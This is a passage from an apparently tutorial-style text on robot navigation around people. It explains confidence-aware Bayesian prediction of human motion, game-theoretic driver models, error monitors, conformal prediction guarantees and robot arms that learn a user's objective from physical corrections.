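| Better | 52.5% | 95.3% |
| Worse | 47.5% | 4.7% |

If the person takes the worse action, the probability that β is 0.1 becomes 47.5 / (47.5 + 4.7), or about 91 per cent. If the person takes the better action, it becomes 52.5 / (52.5 + 95.3), or about 36 per cent. The worse action changes the belief much more because a person with a β of 3 would hardly ever take it, whereas the better action is fairly likely under both values. After one worse action, the person would have to take the better action four times in a row to bring the belief back to roughly where it began.

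The belief then changes the next prediction. Before the robot has seen anything, it gives the worse action a probability of 26 per cent, the average of the two figures in the table. If it sees the person take that action once, the probability rises to 44 per cent. If it sees the expected action instead, the probability falls to 20 per cent. A robot with β fixed at 3 would predict 5 per cent every time.

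A long run of ordinary behaviour could make this robot slow to notice a change. After ten better actions in a row, a single worse one would raise the probability of the low β to only 2.5 per cent. Bajcsy therefore assumes that β itself may change. At each step there is a small chance, ε, that β is redrawn from the starting probabilities, so old observations gradually lose their influence. With ε at 10 per cent, the worse action in the same sequence would raise the probability of the low β to 54 per cent. A larger ε makes the robot lose confidence in its model sooner after a surprise, but it also makes the surprise lose its influence sooner.

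The robot can estimate the person's goal together with β. This helps when the woman is walking to a coffee machine and the robot knows only of two doors. Once she leaves the routes to both doors, her steps are unlikely for either goal at a high β, so lower values become more probable. The robot still does not know where she is going, but it can recognise that its predictions are poor.

### Planning with an uncertain prediction

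To plan with this belief, the robot divides the floor into a grid and calculates, for each candidate β, the probability that the person will be in each cell at each future moment. It then averages these predictions, weighting each by the current probability of its β. When low values of β become more probable, the predicted region widens.

The planner then checks candidate routes. Wind and simplifications in the planner's model of the drone will cause the drone to stray from its route, so Bajcsy computes in advance the largest deviation possible if disturbances stay within set limits. The planner surrounds the drone with a box of that size, adds room for the person, and sums the probability that she will be inside. If the total exceeds the threshold at any moment, the planner rejects the route.

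The planner checks the probability of collision at each moment separately, and Bajcsy uses the highest of these probabilities as an estimate for the whole route. If a route has 20 moments, each with a 0.9 per cent probability of collision, the planner estimates 0.9 per cent for the whole route and accepts it. If the moments were independent, the probability of at least one collision would be about 17 per cent. They are not independent, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a fraction of a second later, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. Bajcsy accepts that the estimate can be too low and relies on frequent replanning to compensate.

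Even when a robot has lost all confidence in its model (β = 0), it does not fall back on the worst-case human model. It expects the woman to choose every step at random, and random steps tend to cancel out. If she can go in four directions, the probability that she walks left four times in a row is 1 in 256, or 0.4 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the planner will ignore the place where that walk ends, although a person avoiding something could easily get there. Bajcsy's plots also show that the further ahead the robot looks, the smaller the share of the reachable floor its prediction covers. Only a threshold of zero would cover all of it, and then the robot would be as conservative as any worst-case planner.

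### The drone tests

Bajcsy's team first flew a palm-sized quadcopter around a real pedestrian, with infrared cameras tracking both. When she turned to avoid the spill, the quadcopter swerved far off its route if β was fixed at a low value. If β was fixed at a high value, it kept going and came dangerously close to her. When it estimated β instead, it made a small correction.

For a larger comparison, 16 people walked 48 paths in three set-ups. In the first, the floor was clear and the robot knew where they were going. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. In the third, they walked to two goals that the robot knew and then back to their starting point, which the robot did not know was a goal. Bajcsy replayed recordings of these paths in a simulation with a drone that either estimated β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. She measured how close the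 drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its own goal.

On the clear floor, all three versions did about equally well, so estimating β did not worsen performance when the model was right. Around the spill, the drone almost always kept a safe distance when it estimated β. With either fixed setting, it came closer and took longer to reach its goal. In the third set-up, the distances were similar, but estimating β saved several seconds.

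Surprisingly, the most cautious setting, β at 0.05, did not keep the drone furthest away. This may be partly because random steps cancel out. A prediction with a very low β spreads out evenly around the person, whereas the averaged prediction is still weighted towards the door, where she eventually goes. The walkers were recordings and could not react to the drone, so the comparison shows how well the method handles unknown puddles and destinations, but not how well it handles people who change course because of the robot.

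### More people and faster robots

People in a group also react to one another, and predicting all these reactions jointly soon takes too much computation. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, predict each person's motion separately, ignoring the others. When two people step around each other, their actions differ from the predictions, so β falls for both and the robots give them more room. To avoid one another, the robots plan in a fixed order of priority, and each treats the published routes of higher-priority robots as moving obstacles. The team tested this with two drones and two people, and in a simulation with five robots and ten pedestrians, in which every robot reached its goal safely.

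The early versions were slow because they calculated a probability for every grid cell. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) note that earlier demonstrations needed slow robots and involved at most two people. Their program instead simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, each with its own β and goal drawn from the current belief. It can update the prediction for one person about 125 times a second. Fast updates matter because a person walking at 1.42 metres per second and a robot approaching at 1 metre per second get 0.24 metres closer in a tenth of a second.

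Lu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. At first the robot was too conservative, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free floor. The researchers then ruled out fast movements for anyone who was standing still. This let the robot get through, at an average of 0.7 metres per second in the test with five people. However, the robot no longer allows for a standing person who suddenly moves off fast. Lu and colleagues report some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people who did not behave as the model assumed. People also often changed course because of the robot, which the model does not account for.

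### Drivers who make room

On the road, the method would be nearly useless if it ignored how drivers react to the robot. A car merging into a roundabout relies on the driver behind to slow down a little. If the robot's model predicts that drivers won't react, the robot will treat every driver who makes room as evidence that the model is wrong, and become cautious even though it has room to merge.

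*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a game in which the two drivers have separate aims and one leads while the other responds. A human follower plans around the robot's actions, while a human leader expects the robot to plan around theirs. The robot does not know which role the other driver has taken, or whether the driver is playing this game at all, so it keeps a joint belief over the role and β.

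This belief feeds into a safety filter. The robot generates trajectories the other car might follow over the next two seconds and discards those with a probability below 0.1 per cent. It then records the range of acceleration and steering in the rest. Suppose the remaining trajectories of a yielding driver all have accelerations between −3 and 0.5 metres per second squared. The filter still solves the worst-case game, but against an opponent who must stay within that range. A driver who can barely accelerate cannot close the gap, so the unsafe set shrinks and the robot may merge.

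If the driver stops behaving as the game predicts, β falls and the candidate trajectories become almost equally likely. None is improbable enough to discard, so the range of accelerations returns to its full width and the unsafe set grows with it. This works only if the cut-off suits the number of candidates. With 500 equally likely trajectories, each has a probability of 0.2 per cent and is kept, but with 2,000, each would have 0.05 per cent and the robot would discard them all just when it should keep them. Calculating a new unsafe set on the road takes too long, so the robot looks it up in a collection prepared beforehand.

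Tian and colleagues compared this filter with the ordinary worst-case filter in simulated traffic, using 20 encounters for each of three kinds of driver. The first kind played the game well, the second played it imperfectly, and the third drove with constant speed and steering commands, like a distracted person. The override rate in the table is the share of time the filter took control from the planner.

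| Scenario | Other driver | Override rate, worst-case filter | Override rate, adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Plays the game | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | Plays it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway | Plays the game | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway | Plays it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

With drivers who played the game, the adaptive filter intervened about 80 per cent less in the roundabout and about two thirds less on the highway. With distracted drivers it behaved almost exactly like the worst-case filter, as it should. Neither filter allowed a collision, but 20 encounters are too few to judge the risk of rare accidents. If each encounter had a one-in-ten chance of a crash, 20 encounters would still pass without one about an eighth of the time.

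Two further tests show what each part of the model contributes. When the researchers kept the game but removed β, so that the robot always trusted its model, 25 per cent of the roundabout encounters with a distracted driver ended in a collision. When they kept β but used a model in which people ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the robot distrusted its model nearly all the time, and the override rate with cooperative drivers was 24.7, slightly worse than the worst-case filter's 23.3.

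The distracted driver is a fairly easy test because constant commands give the robot time to collect evidence. Tian's group also replayed 200 encounters between real cars, treating one car in each as the robot. Their unsafe sets were smaller than the worst-case ones, and the human drivers entered them less often. However, the drivers still entered even the smallest sets the method could produce, which were calculated from what the other car actually did. Ordinary drivers regularly accept situations that the filter classifies as unsafe.

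### Whether the person has noticed the robot

A pedestrian who stops at the kerb because a car is coming is not making progress towards her goal. A model that contains only goals will treat her pause as a surprise and become less certain about her, although she is doing exactly what keeps her safe. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, put the missing motive into the model. In their version a person tries to keep down the sum

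cost = goal cost + c × danger cost

The goal cost grows with the distance to the goal and the effort of moving, and the danger cost grows as the robot comes closer. The number c is 1 for a "concerned" person, who will help to avoid a collision, and 0 for an "unconcerned" person. Unconcerned people may not have seen the robot, may be too young to understand the danger, or may expect the robot to give way.

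The robot infers c from the person's actions by Bayesian updating. In the later version of the calculation, from Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), the person has 25 possible movements. The robot assumes that half the time they take the one that is best for them and that otherwise they pick at random. The best movement therefore has a probability of 52 per cent and every other movement 2 per cent. If the robot starts with a 50 per cent belief that the person is concerned and sees a movement that is best only for a concerned person, that belief rises to 96 per cent.

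Inferring c works poorly when the person does something that fits neither hypothesis, such as running after a hat. With the same figures, the movement has a probability of 2 per cent under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief does not change. The prediction does not widen either, because the share of random behaviour is fixed at one half. Estimating β handles this case better, but inferring c lets the robot learn whether it can count on the person to step aside, which estimating β does not.

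Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also gave the robot a warning signal, which it switches on when the risk of a collision starts to constrain its plan. They simulated 1,000 pedestrians crossing in front of a driverless car. Half were concerned, a quarter stayed unconcerned, and a quarter became concerned once they noticed the signal. With the signal, the car slowed down about 90 per cent less often and made about 70 per cent fewer full stops. Compared with the confidence-aware planner of Fisac and colleagues, the new planner slowed the car down about half as often and made about 70 per cent fewer full stops.

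These figures measure efficiency, and the comparison does not include collision rates. The simulated pedestrians chose their actions with the same kind of formula the robot used to predict them, which favours the new planner. Some of its advantage probably comes from the warning signal, which the older planner does not have. A horn may get a car through a crossing sooner by making people jump back, and whether that is an improvement depends on whose time and comfort count.

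Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested their version on a small wheeled robot, with a person coming straight towards it. The robot distinguished concerned from unconcerned behaviour. Its deviation score was 62 per cent higher when the person was unconcerned, because the robot had to do all the avoiding. The score adds up the squared distance to the robot's goal over time, so it counts delay as well as detours. The robot also has to know in advance how the person weighs progress against danger and how far ahead they plan. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found that a concerned pedestrian can look unconcerned after misjudging where the car is and reacting late.

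### Large learned predictors

The neural networks that most driverless cars use to predict other road users have no β, and a network's own uncertainty estimate is not a reliable substitute. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* notes that systems meant to be certifiable for work beside people add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, because the network's predicted uncertainty does not capture them.

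*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) added an external confidence estimate to Trajectron++, a widely used trajectory predictor. In one case study, the robot car approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second with the right of way, and one of the cars waiting at the side starts to move too early. Trajectron++ bases its predictions partly on neighbouring cars, and since these are all standing still, it predicts that the moving car will stop as well. With the confidence estimate, the robot lowers its confidence in this prediction as soon as the car moves, and detects the possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line. Without it, the robot detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. Stopping within 47.8 metres takes firm but ordinary braking of about 4.6 metres per second squared, while stopping within 5.83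 metres would take nearly 38, several times what tyres can deliver.

More recent work concentrates on deciding when a run of errors is bad enough to justify an alarm. One classical method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose a predictor is normally wrong by about half a metre. A simplified CUSUM monitor subtracts 0.8 metres from each new error, adds the result to a running total that cannot drop below zero, and raises the alarm when the total passes 1.5. Errors of 0.5, 0.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 metres produce totals of 0, 0, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.1, so the alarm comes at the third large error. An alarm level of 0.5 would have caught the first large error, but a single bad measurement would also set it off.

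Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the normal size of a prediction error depends on the situation. In real traffic data, errors often fall into a low group and a high group, and shift between them as the car's surroundings change. A single alarm threshold will therefore either trigger constantly in difficult traffic or miss real trouble in easy traffic. Their monitor identifies which group currently applies and adjusts the threshold, which reduced both detection delay and false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also models how errors switch between such groups over time. It reports consistent improvements over earlier monitors on three real driving datasets, at a speed suitable for use in a moving car.

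These monitors have a broader task than noticing strange behaviour. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) counts animals on the road, countries that drive on the other side, and new kinds of behaviour by familiar road users as unfamiliar inputs. It distinguishes detecting such an input from coping with it, either by predicting well anyway or by switching to a fallback. A CUSUM alarm only detects the input, while a falling β also widens the prediction, which indicates how much extra room the planner should leave.

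### When the evidence comes too late

All of these methods learn from errors that have already happened. Until the woman turns, the robot cannot tell from her movement that she won't walk straight on. After she turns, it keeps acting on the wrong prediction until one or more surprising steps lead it to change its plan.

Even instant detection of a wrong prediction is sometimes too late. The robot in the braking example must start braking 1.20 metres from a person who stands still, but 2.80 metres from one who may walk towards it. Suppose it has predicted that the person will stand still, and is 1.50 metres away when they start walking. It detects this at once and restores the larger unsafe set, but it is already inside that set. It brakes as hard as it can, but 0.4 seconds later the gap has shrunk to 0.20 metres and the robot is still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. Every method that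 shrinks the unsafe set for a cooperative person carries this risk, including the adaptive driving filter.

A wider prediction can also leave the planner with no acceptable route. In one of the tests by Lu and colleagues, the robot kept to its previous path whenever the planner could not find a collision-free one in time, and that path may have been planned before the person did something unexpected. Bajcsy acknowledges that having a safe plan now does not guarantee that one will exist at the next step. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues report the same limitation in their planner and in others that rely on probabilistic human models.

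The robot's measurements of a person can be wrong. Bajcsy's cameras measured positions about 235 times a second in a laboratory, while a robot in a home has to estimate them from its own sensors. A tracking error can look like a sudden sidestep and lower the robot's confidence in a good model, or it can hide a real sidestep. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* reports that developers train and evaluate predictors of whole-body motion on motion-capture recordings and that nobody has tested them on estimated positions.

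## How accurate a model of human behaviour must be

Better predictions would leave a robot with fewer surprises to detect, but nobody can model everything people do, so engineers have to decide where accuracy is worth the effort. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) write that the model should help the interaction succeed, which means that the person stays safe, the task gets done and the person is satisfied. The more this success depends on some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately the robot has to model it.

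Which parts of human behaviour a robot needs to model well depends on the task, as two kitchen tasks show. When a robot and a person made tea together, a good model of how people interpret a robot's movements helped the person tell early what the robot was about to do. A model of the person's arm movements would have added nothing, since the person could work out how to reach for things themselves. When a robot handed a person dishes from a rack, a model of the person's arm movements made the handovers smooth.

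Markkula and Dogar describe human behaviour by two ranges. The feasible range is everything the person can do that still achieves the task at some minimum level. The preferred range is the part of it that the person would choose. Suppose a driver can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared but prefers to stay below 2. A robot car that cuts in and makes the driver brake at 4 is being rude, and one that cuts in so closely that the driver would have to brake at 9 causes a crash. The robot's model can be wrong about exactly how the driver will brake, as long as the robot keeps the driver within these limits.

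The amount of detail needed depends on the manoeuvre. For following another car, it may be enough to model the typical ranges of human speed, distance and braking. The model must also include the occasional late reaction or emergency stop, or the robot will not drive defensively enough. A probability distribution over these events may be enough, without modelling where the driver was looking. Merging is harder to model because drivers pursue a goal over time, signal it with their indicators or their position in the lane, and make room for others according to local custom. Markkula and Dogar regard how to model all this as an open question.

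Their paper makes an argument without testing it experimentally, and they present these lists as hypotheses. They suggest testing these by simplifying one aspect of a model at a time and checking whether the interaction changes. Training a neural network on more recordings does not replace this work, because nobody can tell whether the network is accurate where it matters without first knowing where accuracy matters. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to the competition for better traffic forecasts. A simple method could once raise accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, whereas a great deal of work now gains less than 3 per cent. Human drivers may well predict less accurately than a machine and still coordinate with each other.

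### Errors that change the robot's decision

Researchers often score a predictor by its average displacement error, which is the average distance between where it expected people to be and where they were. This can be a poor measure of safety. Suppose a robot will hit anyone who comes within 0.9 metres of its centre. It predicts that a woman ahead will pass at 1.2 metres, but she passes at 0.7 and they collide. It also predicts that a man behind it will turn left, but he turns right and ends up 3 metres from the predicted spot, which causes no harm.

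The errors are 0.5 metres for the woman and 3 metres for the man, an average of 1.75 metres. A predictor that was wrong about the man by only 1 metre would lower the average to 0.75 metres, but the robot would still hit the woman. The direction of an error also matters. If the woman had passed at 1.7 metres, the error would still have been 0.5 metres, but harmless.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, score prediction errors by their effect on the robot's decision. After an encounter, they calculate the robot's regret, which is the difference in value between the plan it carried out and the best plan it could have chosen had it known what the people would do. A wrong prediction that did not make the plan worse causes no regret.

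Values are hard to compare across situations. In one simulated scene, a robot car predicted that a stopped truck would move off, began to change lanes and crashed. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at a junction. Regret was slightly lower for the crash (11.4) than for the swerve (11.7). The researchers therefore turned the values of the robot's possible plans into probabilities, using the same kind of exponential formula as the noisily rational model, and defined regret as the difference in probability. Regret was then 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

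Oddly, a mistake counts for less in this version if the robot had more ways to avoid it. Suppose the robot chose a plan worth 0 when it could have chosen one worth 10. If there was only one such plan, its probability and the regret are both almost 1. If there were three, each has a probability of about a third, and the regret is only 0.33.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the measures to 96 simulated driving scenes and picked out the 20 worst by each. The scenes with the largest displacement errors overlapped by only 35 per cent with those that had the highest regret. In one scene that only displacement error picked out, the car kept expecting a distant vehicle to change lanes. The researchers then retrained the predictor on different sets of scenes and tested the car on new ones. The table gives its total collision cost in test scenes of the high-regret kind:

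| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

High-regret scenes were clearly the most useful 20 scenes to train on. The researchers call the result competitive with using all the data, but the collision cost was still three times as high, and the test included only three high-regret scenes. The robot can calculate regret only afterwards, from good recordings of where everybody went, and the calculation assumes that people would have done the same if the robot had acted differently.

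Others have since proposed measures with the same aim. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* calls for scores that penalise hazardous errors more heavily than harmless ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) scores predictors on both their accuracy and the range of futures they cover, weighting the two by how critical the traffic situation is. This score tracked driving performance better than conventional error measures did.

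The cleanest demonstration comes from a small grid game without people, in which a player has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) described each state of the game with 12 numbers, only six of which affect the best move. They added noise to different numbers in the player's predictions while keeping the total error almost the same. The player succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one model and 37 per cent with another, although the models' total errors differed by only 1 per cent. Which numbers are relevant also depends on the task. When the researchers made a previously irrelevant colour determine which of two goals was safe, the success rate with a model that had noise in that colour fell from 97 to 82 per cent.

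The researchers knew which numbers were relevant in this game because they had designed it, but they failed when they tried to estimate relevance from data. A small relevant error did not always lead to success either. Among the models that had learned the game from examples, the one with the smallest relevant error reached the goal only 4 per cent of the time. Another model's training data rarely showed the key being picked up. Its average errors were small, but it got that event wrong and never reached the goal. A predictor of human behaviour could fail in the same way if the recordings it is trained on contain hardly any emergencies.

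### Using a model only to rule actions out

A designer who cannot make the model accurate enough can let the robot rely on it less. Bajcsy developed a robust predictor that uses the human model only to rule out very unlikely actions. It calculates the probability of each action the person could take, averaged over their possible goals, and discards any action whose probability is below a threshold. It then treats the remaining actions as equally possible and works out everywhere the person could end up by taking them.

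Suppose the woman with one door ahead of her and another on her left is really walking to a coffee machine halfway between them. With β at 3 and equal belief in both doors, the noisily rational model gives a step forward and a step left a probability of 48 per cent each, and a step back and a step right 1.8 per cent each. A threshold of 2 per cent rules out the last two.

To reach the machine, she steps forward, left, forward and left again. An ordinary Bayesian predictor is built on the assumption that she will head for one of the two doors. It gives only a 0.26 per cent probability that she reaches the machine in four steps, even counting every order of two steps forward and two left. A planner that ignores probabilities below 1 per cent will treat that spot as empty. The robust predictor applies the threshold to each step separately. Given the steps before them, the four steps have probabilities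 of 48, 6, 45 and 3 per cent. All are above the threshold, so the robot keeps clear of the spot.

These figures change from step to step because the predictor updates the robot's belief as it predicts further ahead. If it used the initial belief throughout, it would model a person who picks a new destination at every step.

Bajcsy compared the predictors in simulations with two known goals. She counted a prediction as accurate if it contained the person's whole future path, and measured its caution by how much of the physically reachable area it covered. When the person walked towards a known goal more or less erratically, the robust predictions stayed accurate and covered about 45 per cent of the area, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian ones. A worst-case prediction is always accurate but covers the whole area. In tests with seven unknown destinations and seven hidden obstacles, the Bayesian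 predictor lost more accuracy the further the person's path departed from the model. The robust predictor lost less accuracy than the Bayesian one.

She then repeated the case of the goal in the middle with a real pedestrian and a small wheeled robot. With Bayesian predictions, the robot and the pedestrian collided. With worst-case predictions, the robot had to leave the test area. With robust predictions, it changed course early and reached its goal. The demonstration used a situation in which the Bayesian predictor was bound to do badly, so it gives little evidence of how often such situations arise.

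The robust predictor still fails if the person does something it has ruled out. In the example, it would fail if the woman turned round at the first step. A threshold of 1 per cent would allow for that, but the predictor would then treat all four directions as possible at that step, as the worst-case human model does.

### How soon a robot can learn what someone intends

A robot that updates its model while operating should know how long the updating may take. Bajcsy calculates this with the same mathematics that identifies unsafe states. The state z now consists of the person's position and the robot's current belief about their goal, instead of distance and speed. The person's action h changes both position and belief, because each step moves the person and gives the robot new data. In control theory terms, h is the control input, although the robot does not choose it.

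The designer sets a target, for example that the robot should be 90 per cent sure of the true goal. A function ℓ(z) measures how far the belief is from the target and is 0 or less once it gets there. The equation is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), min over h of V(next z) }

V is the closest the belief can get to the target in the time available, and the time to learn is the earliest moment at which V can be 0 or less. Minimizing over h gives the best case, in which the person's actions reveal the goal as fast as possible. Maximizing over h instead gives the worst case, in which the person hides the goal for as long as possible.

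In the two-door example with β at 1, two steps forward raise the robot's belief in the door ahead from 50 to about 92 per cent, so the best case is two steps. But if the woman steps forward and then left, the belief rises to 75 per cent and falls back to 50, and she could keep the robot uncertain for a long time by continuing to zigzag. To exclude implausible behaviour, Bajcsy allows only actions that have at least a certain probability given the person's true goal. If the minimum is 20 per cent, only the step forward qualifies, and the worst case is also two steps. If it is 10 per cent, the woman can still zigzag. In one simulation of a living room, a person could reveal their goal within 1.03 seconds or conceal it for 5.13 seconds.

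Bajcsy used the worst-case time in a driving simulation. A robot car wants to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, and an oncoming driver may go straight on or turn. Guarding against both possibilities for the whole route would make the robot slow. A contingency planner guards against both only up to a branching time and prepares a separate plan for each possibility after that. If it branches too early, the robot has to pick a plan before it knows what the driver is doing.

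Bajcsy calculated the longest time the robot might need to become 90 per cent sure of either manoeuvre, and used that as the branching time. She compared this planner with one that uses a fixed branching time of about a third of a second and one that never branches. In the table, a negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| Branching time | Robot's initial belief | Distance left to goal | Smallest gap between cars |
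|---|---|---|---|
| Never branches | Not applicable | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Fixed, 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Fixed, 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Fixed, 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Worst-case time to learn | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Worst-case time to learn | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Worst-case time to learn | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

With the calculated branching time, the robot got closer to its goal than it did with the planner that never branches, and it kept nearly as large a gap on average. But the standard deviation of the gap was about 0.8 metres, so an average of 0.55 metres does not rule out contact in individual runs. The fixed branching time was also a weak baseline, chosen to show what happens when a designer guesses badly. The calculation covers only the two manoeuvres in the model, so it does not account for a driver who stops in the middle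 of the junction.

The same method shows the shortest time in which a robot could notice that its model is wrong. Bajcsy applied it to a robot that estimates β for a person in a bookshop, with a model in which everybody is heading for the door. Even if the person's movements gave the clearest possible evidence against the model, the robot would need between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person stood. It would need longer in a cramped corner, where every way out was compatible with heading for the door, than in the open space near the door, where the person could walk away from it. A robot should therefore be more careful around people in tight spaces. So far, the method works only for models with a few unknown quantities.

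### Learning by provoking a reaction

Besides watching people, a robot could act in order to learn about them, for example by moving closer to someone to see whether they step aside. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated three versions of a robot that shares a room with a person, all with a safety filter. The neutral version went to its goal and learned from whatever happened. The risk-seeking version looked for situations in which its model of the person was most uncertain, and the risk-averse version avoided them.

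When the robot was uncertain only about how the person moved on their own, the three versions learned equally well. The risk-seeking robot learned the best model when it did not know how the person would react to it, as measured by its predictions for new starting positions. But it did so by staying close to the person, and its filter intervened 19.7 times in 100 time steps, compared with 6.3 for the neutral robot and 0.9 for the risk-averse one.

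The risk-averse robot shows another way prediction error can mislead. It ran away from the person, and its predictions soon became very accurate because, from a distance, it no longer affected what the person did. But it had learned little about how people react to robots, and its model did worst on new starting positions.

A robot that explores relies heavily on its safety filter. Pandya and Liu's filter has a 99.7 per cent probability of keeping the robot safe, provided that its estimate of its own uncertainty is correct. A robot explores because its model is poor, so that estimate is likely to be least reliable when the robot moves in close. Encouragingly, when the simulated person reacted to the robot from further away, the robot could learn about as well with the filter as without it. But the simulated person's movements came from a formula that combined attraction to a goal with repulsion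 from the robot, and no real people took part. A real person might also object to a robot that approaches them to see what they will do.

### Guarantees from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a guarantee about its next one, without requiring anyone to know why it makes errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain how planners use it. An engineer runs the predictor on N recorded walks that were not in its training data and notes the largest error in each. To get a guarantee with a failure probability of α, the engineer sorts these errors and takes the k-th smallest, where

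k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 19 walks and an α of 10 per cent, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the next person has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying within 0.8 metres of the predicted path for the whole walk. The new walk's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so in 18 cases out of 20 it will be no larger than the 18th smallest of the old ones. The robot therefore keeps an extra 0.8 metres from the predicted path. A guarantee of 99 per cent would need the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the engineer would have to record at least 99 walks.

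The guarantee is an average over everyone the robot meets. If one passer-by in ten is a child, a 90 per cent guarantee could hold even if every child strayed outside the predicted region. The guarantee also requires the new walk to come from the same source as the recorded ones, so that any of them could equally well have been the new one. A robot's own behaviour can break this condition. Suppose the engineer recorded pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car. The prediction errors are small, so the planner lets the car drive faster and pass closer. Pedestrians now behave differently, and the planner can no longer use the old errors to estimate how far they may stray. If the engineer records new walks, the margin changes, which changes the car's behaviour and, in turn, the pedestrians' behaviour.

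Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this circularity by changing the robot's plan in steps. The robot starts with a margin large enough to be safe, say 2 metres, and collects data with it. Before switching to a new plan, it adds an allowance for how much the switch could alter people's paths, so that the guarantee still holds under the new plan. Suppose the measured margin is 0.8 metres, and each change of 1 m/s² in the robot's acceleration shifts people's paths by at most 0.5 metres. If the new plan changes the acceleration by 0.4 m/s², the allowance is 0.2 metres and the new margin is 1 metre.

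This method requires a known limit on how strongly people react, and it requires that small changes in the robot's plan cause only small changes in people's paths. The second condition is doubtful at a kerb. If a car drives slightly slower, a pedestrian who would have waited may cross instead, and soon be metres from where they would have stood.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the cycle of measuring and replanning until the margin settles. Whether it settles depends on how strongly people respond. If changing the margin by 1 metre alters people's behaviour enough to shift the next measured margin by half a metre, the changes shrink with each round. If the shift is more than a metre, they can keep growing. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent compared with other conformal methods. The guarantee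 applies once behaviour has settled, because until then each margin is based on how people behaved in the previous round.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating how people would respond to each plan the robot considers and computing a new margin for that plan. The guarantee therefore holds for real people only to the extent that they react like the simulated ones.

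## Learning the wrong objective from a person

A robot's mistake about what a person wants can last much longer than a mistake about where they are walking, which usually lasts for a few steps. The robot acts on the wrong objective in every task until a person notices and corrects it. For example, a robot arm that underestimates how much its user minds a tilted mug will keep spilling coffee until the user intervenes.

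Such an arm has an objective that includes height and tilt, which a person might care about, but gives them the wrong weights. People differ in how they want their mugs carried, so designers cannot set these weights in advance, and the robot has to infer them from what its user does.

### How a push changes the objective

Robot arms most commonly respond to a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes and returns to the path when they let go. This makes contact gentle, but the arm learns nothing from the push, so the person has to push again next time.

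Bajcsy and her colleagues kept the springy arm and added learning. Their arm looks for the path with the lowest cost, which for a mug might be

cost = path length + w_height × height + w_tilt × tilt

When someone pushes, the arm bends its planned path in the direction of the force. The start and end stay fixed and neighbouring points move together, so the result is a smooth detour. The arm assumes that the person would prefer this bent path to the planned one. It measures each feature along both paths and changes each weight:

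new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

The number α sets how much a single correction changes the weights. If the push lowers the mug, the height feature falls, so the weight on height rises and increases the penalty for holding the mug high. The arm then replans the whole path with the new weights.

The rule comes from the noisily rational model, applied to paths instead of footsteps. The arm assumes that people tend to push it towards paths that cost less by their own standards, without using more effort than they need. Write Δ for the change in a feature and w for its weight. The best new weight is the one that maximises

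−w × Δ − (w − w_old)² / (2α)

The first term favours a weight that makes the bent path score better than the planned one, and the second keeps the new weight close to the old one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule w = w_old − α × Δ.

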